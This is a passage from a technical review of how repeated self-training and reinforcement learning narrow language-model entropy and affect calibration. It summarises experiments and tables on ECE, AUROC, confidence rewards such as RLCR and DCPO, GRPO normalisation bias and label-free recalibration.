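Sumit and colleagues started with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 3,000 questions from the datasets TriviaQA and NQ-Open. In each of five rounds, the model answered every question once in at most 32 tokens. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA for two passes over all 3,000 answers, right or wrong, and used the resulting model in the next round.

The model sampled at a temperature of 1 with top-p set to 0.95. Top-p sampling keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04, it drops the third and samples the others with probabilities of 0.83 and 0.17. If one token has a probability of 0.95 or more, the sampler always picks it. Training on the sampled output therefore raises the probability of the tokens that top-p keeps.

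This effect is self-reinforcing. The share of steps at which a single token had a probability of at least 0.95 rose from 73% at the start to 90% after five rounds, while the share of the model's entropy that the sampler preserved fell from 81% to 64%.

The standard loop cut the average token entropy of the generated answers from 0.293 to 0.117 nats over four rounds. The table shows the results when Sumit and colleagues changed the number of passes or switched top-p off. "Entropy kept" is the average ratio of one round's entropy to the previous round's.

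| Training in each round | Entropy kept per round | Fall over four rounds | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two passes, top-p 0.95 | 0.795 | 60% | 3 |
| Two passes, no top-p | 0.856 | 46% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 0.881 | 40% | 3 |
| One pass, top-p 0.95 | 0.944 | 21% | 3 |
| One pass, no top-p | 1.003 | None | 1 |

Removing the second pass eliminated about 75% of the fall in entropy per round, measured on a log scale, while removing top-p eliminated about 32%. These shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so the effects are nearly additive. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 four rounds later.

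The run on half the answers took as many optimiser steps as one pass over all of them, but entropy fell about twice as far. The benefit of a single pass therefore doesn't come only from training for fewer steps.

The flat result fits the zero-gradient argument very well, but it comes from a single seed. The argument is also exact only for the first update of a round, because later updates use samples from a slightly older version of the model. This matters less with fresh samples. Zenil and colleagues show that, with unlimited exact samples, the expected loss is lowest when the new model's distribution matches the old model's. If an update moves the model away from that distribution, training on later samples tends to move it back.

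### More confidence and the same accuracy

To see whether sharpening changed the model's confidence on other questions, Sumit and colleagues tested the model after each round on 600 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the option letters, after correcting for its general preference for some letters over others.

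The untrained model was already badly overconfident. Its mean confidence was 96.3% and its accuracy 57.3%, so its ECE of 0.391 could hardly get worse. Sumit and colleagues therefore first calibrated it by temperature scaling, using half of the questions to choose the temperature and the other half to test it, then swapping the halves. The average temperature was 10.5, and it cut ECE to 0.074. They applied the same temperatures after five rounds and calculated

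calibration drift = mean confidence − accuracy.

The drift was +0.049, so the model had become overconfident by about five percentage points. Accuracy had hardly changed, falling from 57.3% to 56.7%, and AUROC had fallen only from 0.711 to 0.704. But accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, which are the ones where a user would trust it most. That is about eight more wrong answers out of 120.

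AUROC reflected little of this because it weights every pair of right and wrong answers equally. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, a statistically significant drop in all three seeds.

The overall damage to calibration was still small. After five rounds, ECE was 0.090 with the original temperature and 0.089 with one refitted on the correct answers. Calibration drift this small may matter less than the extra mistakes among the most confident answers, which a new temperature can't correct.

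### Remedies for calibration or for ranking

Sumit and colleagues tested several methods that other groups had proposed to counter collapse or overconfidence. The next table shows averages over three seeds after five rounds. The last column uses a temperature chosen without using the correct answers, by a method described below.

| Method | AUROC | Calibration drift | Accuracy, most confident fifth | ECE, original temperature | ECE, entropy matched |
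|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.711 | – | 86.7% | 0.074 | – |
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 80.0% | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Half the answers, two passes | 0.721 | −0.003 | 81.7% | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 84.4% | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 83.1% | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 83.1% | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 90.8% | 0.147 | 0.094 |
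| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 88.3% | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 88.1% | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. Like the entropy bonus and the single pass, it weakens the pressure towards certainty. All three methods kept drift within 0.02 of zero, but none improved AUROC by a statistically significant amount. They lower the model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which does little to separate the two.

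Focal loss multiplies each token's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the token's probability and γ is a setting. With γ = 2, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01 and one with probability 0.5 gets 0.25, so training concentrates on tokens the model is unsure about. Training on two exact samples per question has a related effect. Samples that disagree train the model toward different answers and keep it uncertain on that question, while samples that agree reinforce the same answer. Models are more often wrong where their samples disagree, which may explain the better ranking. But both methods lowered confidence too far.

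The evidence for better ranking is weaker than it appears in the table. The p-values against the standard loop were 0.009 for focal loss and 0.011 for two samples, uncorrected for multiple comparisons. Neither meets the threshold of about 0.007 that a Bonferroni correction for seven methods would require. Focal loss was also not clearly better than training on half the answers (p = 0.127), so part of its gain may come from learning less from the model's own answers.

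Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers produced the largest drift, −0.190. The model's entropy on its own answers roughly tripled over four rounds. Calibration appeared to improve on raw ECE because the untrained model was so overconfident that almost any reduction in confidence would help. When the starting model was already calibrated, the method lowered confidence too far. Accuracy on the test questions didn't improve, at 56.9%, even though half of the training answers came from an outside source.

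Selecting answers by confidence increased drift and made entropy fall faster. In a single-seed test, Sumit and colleagues trained on the half of the answers about which the model was most confident. Drift was +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. They note that Fu and colleagues proved that a similar filter prevents collapse when the original model scores several candidates. A method designed to prevent collapse can therefore still increase overconfidence.

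Entropy on generated answers was also a poor predictor of calibration on other questions. With truncated cross-entropy, drift stayed near zero even though entropy fell by about 52% over four rounds. In the single-pass run without top-p, entropy stayed flat but drift ended at −0.073.

### Matching the starting model's entropy

In most of these runs, one new temperature per round was enough to repair calibration. Finding that temperature normally requires correct answers, but Sumit and colleagues adapted a method that avoids this:

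1. Calibrate the starting model once, using questions with known answers.
2. Record its mean entropy over the answer options on a fixed set of questions.
3. After each round, choose the temperature that gives the new model the same mean entropy on those questions.

For every method in the table, entropy matching gave an ECE within 0.010 of the value from a temperature refitted on correct answers. The one exception found was label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong tokens. In its single-seed run, ECE was 0.102 with entropy matching and 0.081 with refitting, perhaps because smoothing changes the distribution's shape in a way that no single temperature can undo.

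Entropy matching also worked on Qwen3-8B. In one run trained only on reference answers, it cut ECE from 0.247 to 0.057, slightly lower than the 0.059 that refitting gave.

Combining entropy matching with focal loss gave the best ranking and roughly the same ECE as the standard loop. After rescaling, its AUROC was 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop. Rescaling changed AUROC slightly because, with more than two options, a temperature can alter which of two questions has the higher confidence.

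Unless the model is calibrated first, matching its entropy preserves its original overconfidence. The method also assumes that accuracy stays about the same. If training with a checker raises accuracy from 57% to 80%, a well-calibrated model should become more confident, but matching the old entropy would hold its mean confidence near 57%. If accuracy fell instead, the method would leave the model overconfident. Sumit and colleagues couldn't observe either problem, because accuracy hardly changed in any of their runs.

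The experiments use no reward or correctness filter, and they compare the remedies on only one small model with multiple-choice questions. The results show the effect of training on self-generated text by itself, but a real improvement loop also changes what the model gets right.

### Confidence in other self-improvement loops

*EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated self-training on successful reasoning paths raises accuracy but makes models overconfident. The filter formula suggests that this happens because fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of passing the filter, while the model learns nothing from the discarded wrong answers about when to be unsure. High confidence is harmless on the training questions if the kept answers are right, but it may spread to questions the model still often gets wrong.

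A model can also become more overconfident while its weights stay fixed. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied rounds in which a model answers a question, writes feedback on its own answer and then revises it. They tested Llama-2-7B-Chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on all 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured ECE with ten confidence bins. They compared three approaches:

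- **Basic prompting.** The model answers and revises without writing out its reasoning.
- **Chain-of-thought prompting.** The model first writes up to 128 or 512 tokens of reasoning.
- **Fine-tuning.** The model trains for five epochs on an existing set of corrected answers, then goes through the same rounds of revision.

Huang and colleagues report that ECE generally rose over the rounds. High-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round than in the first. Llama-2's ECE was highest with basic prompting but stayed below 0.7, and fine-tuning lowered its ECE and raised its accuracy. The DeepSeek model had a higher ECE, and fine-tuning raised it further.

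These results are often relevant to self-improvement in practice, but they provide little evidence about repeated fine-tuning, since even the fine-tuned models were trained only once. The rise in ECE must have a cause other than repeated fine-tuning, such as the model's own earlier answer and feedback in the prompt. Huang and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards their own output.

They also tested when to recalibrate, using an auxiliary network that predicts a suitable temperature. According to the abstract, recalibrating after every round works best. But in the results section, this left ECE relatively high, and recalibrating once after the last round lowered it most. This agrees with Sumit and colleagues' finding that a temperature fitted at the start can go out of date.

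### Outside data as an entropy reservoir

Mixing in outside data can stop the random narrowing. Zenil and colleagues model this by replacing a fraction α of the model's distribution with a fixed reference distribution in each round, which multiplies the difference between the two distributions by 1 − α. If α is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, a tenth of the original difference remains after nine rounds, and it continues to shrink toward zero. If α falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the original difference always remains.

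The model can therefore converge to the reference even if the share of outside data, α, falls towards zero, provided that the sum of the shares over all rounds is infinite. With finite samples, the number of samples per round, N, must also grow fast enough for Nα to increase without limit. Otherwise sampling noise can outweigh the correction.

Chen (2025), in *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection*, calls any such outside source an entropy reservoir. Without one, a model that exactly fits m samples has an entropy of at most ln m, because it can produce at most m different outputs. If a reservoir with an entropy of H makes up a fraction λ of the training distribution, the entropy of the mixture is at least λH. For example, if 10% of the data comes from a reservoir with an entropy of 2 nats, the mixture has an entropy of at least 0.2 nats.

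Both bounds follow easily when the model fits its data perfectly. For an imperfect fit, Chen subtracts an error term, but the proof assumes a limit on how fast the slope of the entropy function changes. For Shannon entropy, that rate grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Many probabilities approach zero in a collapse, so the bound with the error term is doubtful there.

These finite-sample theories fit the zero-gradient argument, because the average gradient can be zero while random deviations from it still cause narrowing. They don't explain why real loops narrow so quickly. For 3,000 samples, a limit of ln m is about 8 nats, far above the entropies measured here, although the comparison is loose because those are averages per token. Chen acknowledges that real collapse can be much faster than the theory suggests and points to decoding methods that favour likely tokens. Experiments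 by Sumit and colleagues support this explanation, but fitting the same answers twice had an even larger effect.

Chen's own tests can't separate these causes. In one, distilgpt2, a small language model, sampled from its 20 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7 and trained on the results. The variety of its word pairs fell, and its predictions of real text became much worse. Replacing 10% of the data with reservoir text largely prevented both problems. But top-20 sampling and a low temperature remove entropy before training, so the fall doesn't specifically support the finite-sample theory.

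A reservoir also doesn't have to contain correct information. Chen counts a uniform distribution as a reservoir, and it would keep entropy up without making any right answer more likely than a wrong one. Reference answers can keep entropy up and also make right answers more likely, though in the experiments above they mostly lowered the model's confidence on the test questions.

### Truncated loss when real data keep arriving

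Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) introduce truncated cross-entropy in *ForTIFAI*. They observe that a model fine-tuned on its own text assigns that text high probabilities, so tokens it predicts very confidently are likely to be machine-generated. Truncated cross-entropy sets the loss on these tokens to zero, so more of the training signal comes from unusual tokens.

They explain the idea with a bell curve. Suppose biased sampling cuts the variance by 10% in each round. Training only on samples more than a standard deviations from the mean multiplies the variance by

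1 + a φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)),

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At a = 0.13 the factor is 1.11, which cancels the loss while discarding only about 10% of the samples. Discarding too many makes the variance grow without limit.

To test this in language models, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B in six stages. At each stage after the first, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data, and the researchers added new human text, the same amount each time, so the share of human text fell from 100% to about a sixth. The table gives the average score on three tests of grammar, common sense and factual recall for models trained on Wikipedia text.

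| Model | Loss | Human text only | After five stages with synthetic text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary | 65.9% | 59.4% | −6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Truncated | 67.8% | 61.1% | −6.7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Ordinary | 67.6% | 60.6% | −7.0 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Truncated | 68.9% | 61.5% | −7.4 |

Models trained with the truncated loss scored higher throughout, even before they saw any synthetic text, but their scores then fell slightly more than those of the other models. On these averages, the truncated loss seems to improve fine-tuning without protecting against collapse.

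The evidence for a defence comes from separately testing the models on facts from the first portion of text, which they rewrote at every stage. Llama's accuracy fell below 75% between the first and second rewrites with the ordinary loss, and after the third with the truncated loss. The paper reports this as a 2.3-fold delay in its abstract and a 1.7-fold delay in its conclusion. Neither figure is precise, because the result depends on one threshold and random guessing scores 50%.

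### Larger models and mixed outcomes

Some groups report that self-training improves models, while others report collapse. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* that the groups usually ran different experiments. Reports of improvement tend to involve strong models, carefully designed prompts and filtered data, while reports of collapse tend to involve small models and unfiltered text.

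To separate these factors, they ran a loop on two strong open models, OLMo-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, the model generated a billion tokens of text, then continued pre-training on that text. In some runs the model started each text from nothing, and in others it started from 3 or 64 tokens of the original training data. The next table shows the average score on six benchmarks and the perplexity on the original data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

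| Text used to start generation | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| None, round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |
| 3 tokens, round 3 | 58.4 | 11.99 | 63.1 | 10.07 |
| 64 tokens, round 3 | 59.0 | 12.01 | 63.6 | 10.12 |

Every run ended slightly worse than it began, by 0.9 to 2.2 points. Unfiltered self-training therefore didn't improve even a strong starting model, though it didn't cause a dramatic collapse within three rounds.

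The training settings alone don't explain the decline. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the models on a billion tokens of real text from a later stage of OLMo-2's pre-training, the 7B model's score rose from 59.9 to 60.6 and the 13B model's score stayed at 65.3. One round of training on self-generated text lowered the 13B model's score to 64.5.

Filtering by perplexity didn't raise the score above its starting point either. The researchers generated three times as much text for the 7B model and trained on the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity. After one round, the scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without a filter. Training on the lowest or middle third therefore avoided most or all of the drop in score. Perplexity is calculated from the model's own probabilities, so filtering by it adds no outside information about which texts are accurate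 or useful.

Loss of diversity doesn't clearly explain the decline. Nakamura and colleagues measured diversity by how much the generated texts differed in meaning. Among the third-round 7B runs, the one that started from 64 tokens had the least diverse text but the best score. Text quality seems to matter more. GPT-4o preferred the original training data to this run's third-round texts in 84% of comparisons, and to those of the other two 7B runs in 98%. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that successful self-improvement probably depends on the knowledge people build into the prompts and filters.

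## Overconfidence after reinforcement learning, and its correction

Repeated fine-tuning made a small model slightly overconfident while its accuracy stayed the same. Reinforcement learning with a verifiable reward usually raises both accuracy and confidence, so calibration gets better or worse depending on which rises more.

### What the reward favours

Suppose a model writes an answer and then its confidence in that answer, and the answer is right 60% of the time. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is 0.6 whether the stated confidence is 60% or 99%, because the confidence comes after the answer and can't affect whether it is right. By the zero-gradient argument in the previous section, the expected gradient on the confidence tokens is then zero, at least with one update per batch. Stated confidence can change only through sampling noise or through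 weights it shares with the rest of the response.

The same reward does favour higher implied confidence. Suppose that for a group of similar questions, one method is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. A model that uses each method in proportion to its chance of success scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. A model that always uses the better method scores 0.60, so training favours complete certainty in a guess that is wrong 40% of the time.

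Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, that without an entropy term, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. Their proof shows only that at least one optimal policy does this. If 32 wordings all lead to the right answer, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so it is also optimal.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, then

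reward = z − (q − z)².

The table gives the reward for the model that is right 60% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward | Expected reward, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 1.00 | −0.98 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

If an answer is right with probability p and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². Reporting q = p maximizes this and gives an expected reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

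A logarithmic penalty works less well because it can favor deliberately wrong answers. A model that honestly reports 60% confidence receives an average reward of 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073, but it would receive 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues therefore require a bounded penalty.

### Token probabilities after training

Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Before training, right responses generally had higher values. Training with GRPO raised the values for both and narrowed the gap.

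Jin and colleagues repeated this with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002, where a negative coefficient rewards low entropy. Each step down in the coefficient led to a greater loss of entropy, more confidence and less separation between right and wrong responses. They describe the link with miscalibration only as a potential correlation.

Part of this result follows from the definitions, since the average log-probability of tokens sampled at a temperature of 1 is the negative of the entropy estimate described earlier. The narrower gap between right and wrong responses is more informative, but it doesn't prove that the ranking got worse. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, and the gaps between them tend to shrink as they get closer to it. If right responses move from −0.2 to −0.02 and wrong ones from −0.4 to −0.04, the gap shrinks tenfold but right responses still rank higher.

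Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on maths problems and reported its calibration scores. Average confidence rose steadily during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The next table gives averages over five maths benchmarks, with confidence based on token probabilities. Positive calibration error (PCE) is meant to count only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
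|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |

ECE improved as accuracy rose, while overconfidence and ranking got worse. But by the paper's formula, PCE can't be higher than ECE because it adds up only some of the same terms, so the published PCE values may instead be averages over the overconfident bins alone. The paper defines confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response. With an average probability of 0.99 per token, this product would be about 0.007 for a 500-token response, so the reported confidence probably comes from a different calculation.

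Token probabilities can still be useful after reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that they separated right from wrong responses poorly at first, but that the two groups' probabilities diverged rapidly once the model had committed to a line of reasoning. Filtering finished answers by confidence helped substantially.

### Stated confidence before and after training

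Three groups measured stated confidence before and after training with a correctness-only reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on eight maths and eight non-maths benchmarks in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often lack the information it needed.

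| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, six other tasks | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | 59.3% → 64.2% | 0.344 → 0.315 | 0.719 → 0.732 |
| Wang and colleagues, other tasks | 45.4% → 43.9% | 0.469 → 0.515 | 0.657 → 0.642 |
| Ma and colleagues, maths | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

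ECE fell in the training domain and rose outside it, apparently because stated confidence rose by about seven points on both sets of tasks, while accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA and by less than one elsewhere. The rise in confidence is inferred from figures reported by Damani and colleagues. After training, ECE was almost exactly 1 minus accuracy on both sets of tasks, and AUROC was 0.50, which is what a model would score if it stated 100% confidence for every answer. The untrained model's figures imply an average stated confidence of about 93%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

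Damani and colleagues prompted this model to state its confidence only during evaluation, not during training, so the rise in confidence must have come through shared weights.

There is less evidence on how confidence changes across successive checkpoints, and it doesn't always show a rise. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes runs in which the stated confidence of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct settled near 10% and stayed there for hundreds of steps while training accuracy improved. This happened with a correctness-only reward and with two rewards that scored confidence. The model often expressed high confidence in its written analysis but gave the number 10, so it may have been treating a 100-point scale as a 10-point one.

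### Do stated and implied confidence move together?

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can both be too high and still differ in how well they rank answers. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues measured the average probability of the answer tokens after correctness-only training. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.36, almost the same as for stated confidence. But its AUROC was 0.72, so it still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, while stated confidence was at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50.

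In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, AUROC fell for both token probabilities and stated confidence. PCE rose for token probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence. Earlier work reviewed in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models. Researchers need to measure both because their calibration can differ.

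*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the stated confidence of reasoning models is better calibrated than that of ordinary models, and that it improves as the reasoning unfolds. Ordinary models also improved when their prompts contained three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. The paper therefore attributes the better calibration to the way reasoning models reason before answering. This is compatible with the results above, since longer reasoning can help calibration even if rewarding only correctness harms it.

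### Random outcomes and GRPO's normalisation

A reward that scores a model's stated confidence can still produce overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts the reward. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) tested this on questions with random outcomes, where the best probability to report is often far from 0% or 100%. The reward was the log of the model's stated probability for the outcome that occurred.

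The first task had 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden probability of a "yes". The model was a table of adjustable probabilities over 99 possible reports. In the second task, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell, and the outcomes came from real experiments. The alternatives to GRPO were PPO and RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

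| Training | ECE, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the synthetic task, GRPO learned to report 1% for every category with a probability below one half and 99% for every category above it. Accuracy was about the same for all four methods because it depended only on which side of 50% a report fell. For the gene task, Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the checkpoint that was best for the other methods. GRPO's validation reward had begun to fall much earlier, so the 0.292 is not its best result.

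The cause is GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the true probability is 70%, and half of a group reports 70% while the other half reports 90%. All the reports are scored against the same outcome. The table gives the advantage of reporting 90%.

| | "Yes" occurs (70%) | "No" occurs (30%) | Expected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the division | +0.13 | −0.55 | −0.08 |
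| With the division | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

Without the division, the large penalty for being confidently wrong outweighs the more frequent small gains. The division makes the penalty and the gains the same size, so training favors the more extreme report. Bereket and Leskovec also calculated advantages for a Brier reward and found a similar bias, but they didn't train models with that reward.

This bias should be weaker in ordinary RLCR groups, where some rollouts are right and others wrong. But if all the rollouts give the same answer, they share one outcome, as in these experiments. Dividing by the standard deviation could then push stated confidence towards an extreme on the prompts where the model's answers have already narrowed.

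### Rewards that score confidence

RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for correctness-only training, while lowering accuracy by less than one point. On the other tasks, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. RLCR also requires the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, but the reward matters more. Without the analysis, RLCR still had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

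A separate classifier, trained to predict whether the correctness-only model was right, had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tasks. It nearly matched RLCR on calibration but required a second large model.

Ma and colleagues argue that combining accuracy and calibration in one reward harms accuracy. In their tests, RLCR, which combines them, scored 32.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 40.0% for GRPO. They reason that if confident responses are more often right, a training step that raises accuracy also raises confidence, whereas an overconfident model needs to become less confident. But their derivation holds accuracy fixed when calculating the calibration gradient. Higher accuracy also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is how calibration error (ECE) fell in their own GRPO run.

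The DCPO method gives separate rewards to the reasoning and to the confidence that follows it. The target for confidence combines the rollout's own correctness with the share of correct rollouts in its group. On five maths benchmarks, DCPO had 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128. Under GRPO, accuracy was 57.4% and stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372.

DCPO penalises the absolute gap between confidence and target rather than the squared gap, which can favour overstated confidence. If the target were only the rollout's own correctness, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% confidence, but only 0.40 for reporting 99%. Using the group's success rate as the target reduces this problem, but Ma and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes a scoring rule that always favours reporting the true probability.

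Wang and colleagues compared DCPO with four other methods on Qwen3-8B, starting either from the original model or from one prepared with their own step, CalibSFT. ReDoubt trains confidence after the reasoning is finished and fixed. CoCA has the model state its confidence before its answer. C3RL and RLCR train accuracy and confidence together.

| Method | ECE, maths | ECE, other tasks | ECE after CalibSFT, maths | ECE after CalibSFT, other tasks |
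|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.315 | 0.515 | – | – |
| RLCR | 0.145 | 0.312 | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| ReDoubt | 0.169 | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.189 |
| CoCA | 0.200 | 0.241 | 0.185 | 0.189 |
| DCPO | 0.122 | 0.324 | 0.104 | 0.173 |
| C3RL | 0.281 | 0.480 | 0.144 | 0.174 |

DCPO did best on maths without CalibSFT, but ECE was much higher outside the training domain for four of the five methods and somewhat higher for CoCA. RLCR had slightly higher maths accuracy than correctness-only training here (65.3% against 64.2%), so the loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues found doesn't always occur.

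CalibSFT samples 50 responses per question, then fine-tunes the model to state a confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. With a success rate of 60%, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one, so the average target across all responses is still 60%. Wang and colleagues train on equal numbers of responses for each target, because 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. They train the stated confidence on every response, but the reasoning only on the right ones.

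A low ECE may mean only that a model has learned its average success rate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), confidence training lowered an agent's ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. The agent succeeded at 5.7% of steps, and its average confidence fell from 47.5% to between 8.2% and 16.3%. The paper attributes much of the improvement in ECE to this drop in average confidence and relies on AUROC to test whether the agent could tell success from failure.

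Other work changes when or how models express confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) criticises methods that ask for only one confidence estimate, because uncertainty can differ before and after reasoning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) replaces the written number with a differentiable readout, which should let a calibration loss train confidence directly.

### Recalibrating at test time without labels

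All the confidence rewards above require correct answers or observed outcomes. Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, use the model's assessment of its own answer instead. Their method, SECL, relies on P(True), the probability of the token "True" when a prompt asks whether an answer is correct:

1. The model answers a question and states a confidence on a ten-level scale.
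2. The original model, without any of SECL's updates, supplies P(True) for that answer and for several alternatives.
3. The method divides exp(P(True)/τ) for the answer by the sum of the same quantity over all the options, where τ is a temperature.
4. If the result differs from the stated confidence by more than one level, a small LoRA update moves the stated confidence towards it.

Normalising against the alternatives corrects for a model's tendency to output "True" for almost anything. If P(True) is 0.9 for the answer and for each of four alternatives, the normalised value is 0.2. The updates are deliberately small, so a stated confidence of 0.90 and a normalised value of 0.30 give a training target of 0.825.

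Hedna and colleagues tested SECL on 2,000 questions from four benchmarks in sequence. To save computation, SECL updates in bursts of 50 questions when the model's output entropy suggests that the type of question has changed.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, reversed order | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.068 | 0.510 | 0.587 |
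| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.225 | 0.083 | 0.189 | 0.684 | 0.643 |
| Gemma 2-2B | 0.256 | 0.056 | 0.149 | 0.558 | 0.548 |
| Phi 3.5-Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.173 | 0.600 | 0.521 |

ECE fell by 56% to 78% with the benchmarks in their original order, but by as little as 16% with the order reversed. AUROC fell on three of the four models. The normalised signal had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72, so SECL learned the right general level of confidence but lost much of the signal's ability to rank answers.

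The printed formula may contribute to this. P(True) lies between 0 and 1, so for a question with four options the result can't exceed 0.58 with τ = 0.7, or 0.32 with τ = 3, the value used for Llama 3.1-8B. If the implementation follows the formula, SECL lowers confidence even on easy questions. The updates need no labels, but Hedna and colleagues chose τ from preliminary runs and tuned other settings by ECE, which requires knowing the correct answers.

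SECL works only if a model is better at judging answers than at stating its confidence in them. It trains the model to match the confidence in its training signal, even when that signal is overconfident. On Qwen2.5-3B, normalised P(True) was less well calibrated than stated confidence at every temperature tried, so SECL had no useful signal to learn from. Replacing P(True) with agreement among ten samples raised the ECE of Llama 3.2-3B from 0.170 to 0.432.

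The signal could therefore fail after lock-in. If a model answers 54 to 7 × 8 and also assigns "True" a high probability for 54 and a low one for the alternatives, SECL has no basis for lowering the model's confidence. The entropy trigger could fail too, because its formula responds to rises in entropy. New questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly could lower entropy, so no update would start. Hedna and colleagues didn't test SECL on models that had trained repeatedly on their own answers.

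### Does entropy loss cause miscalibration?

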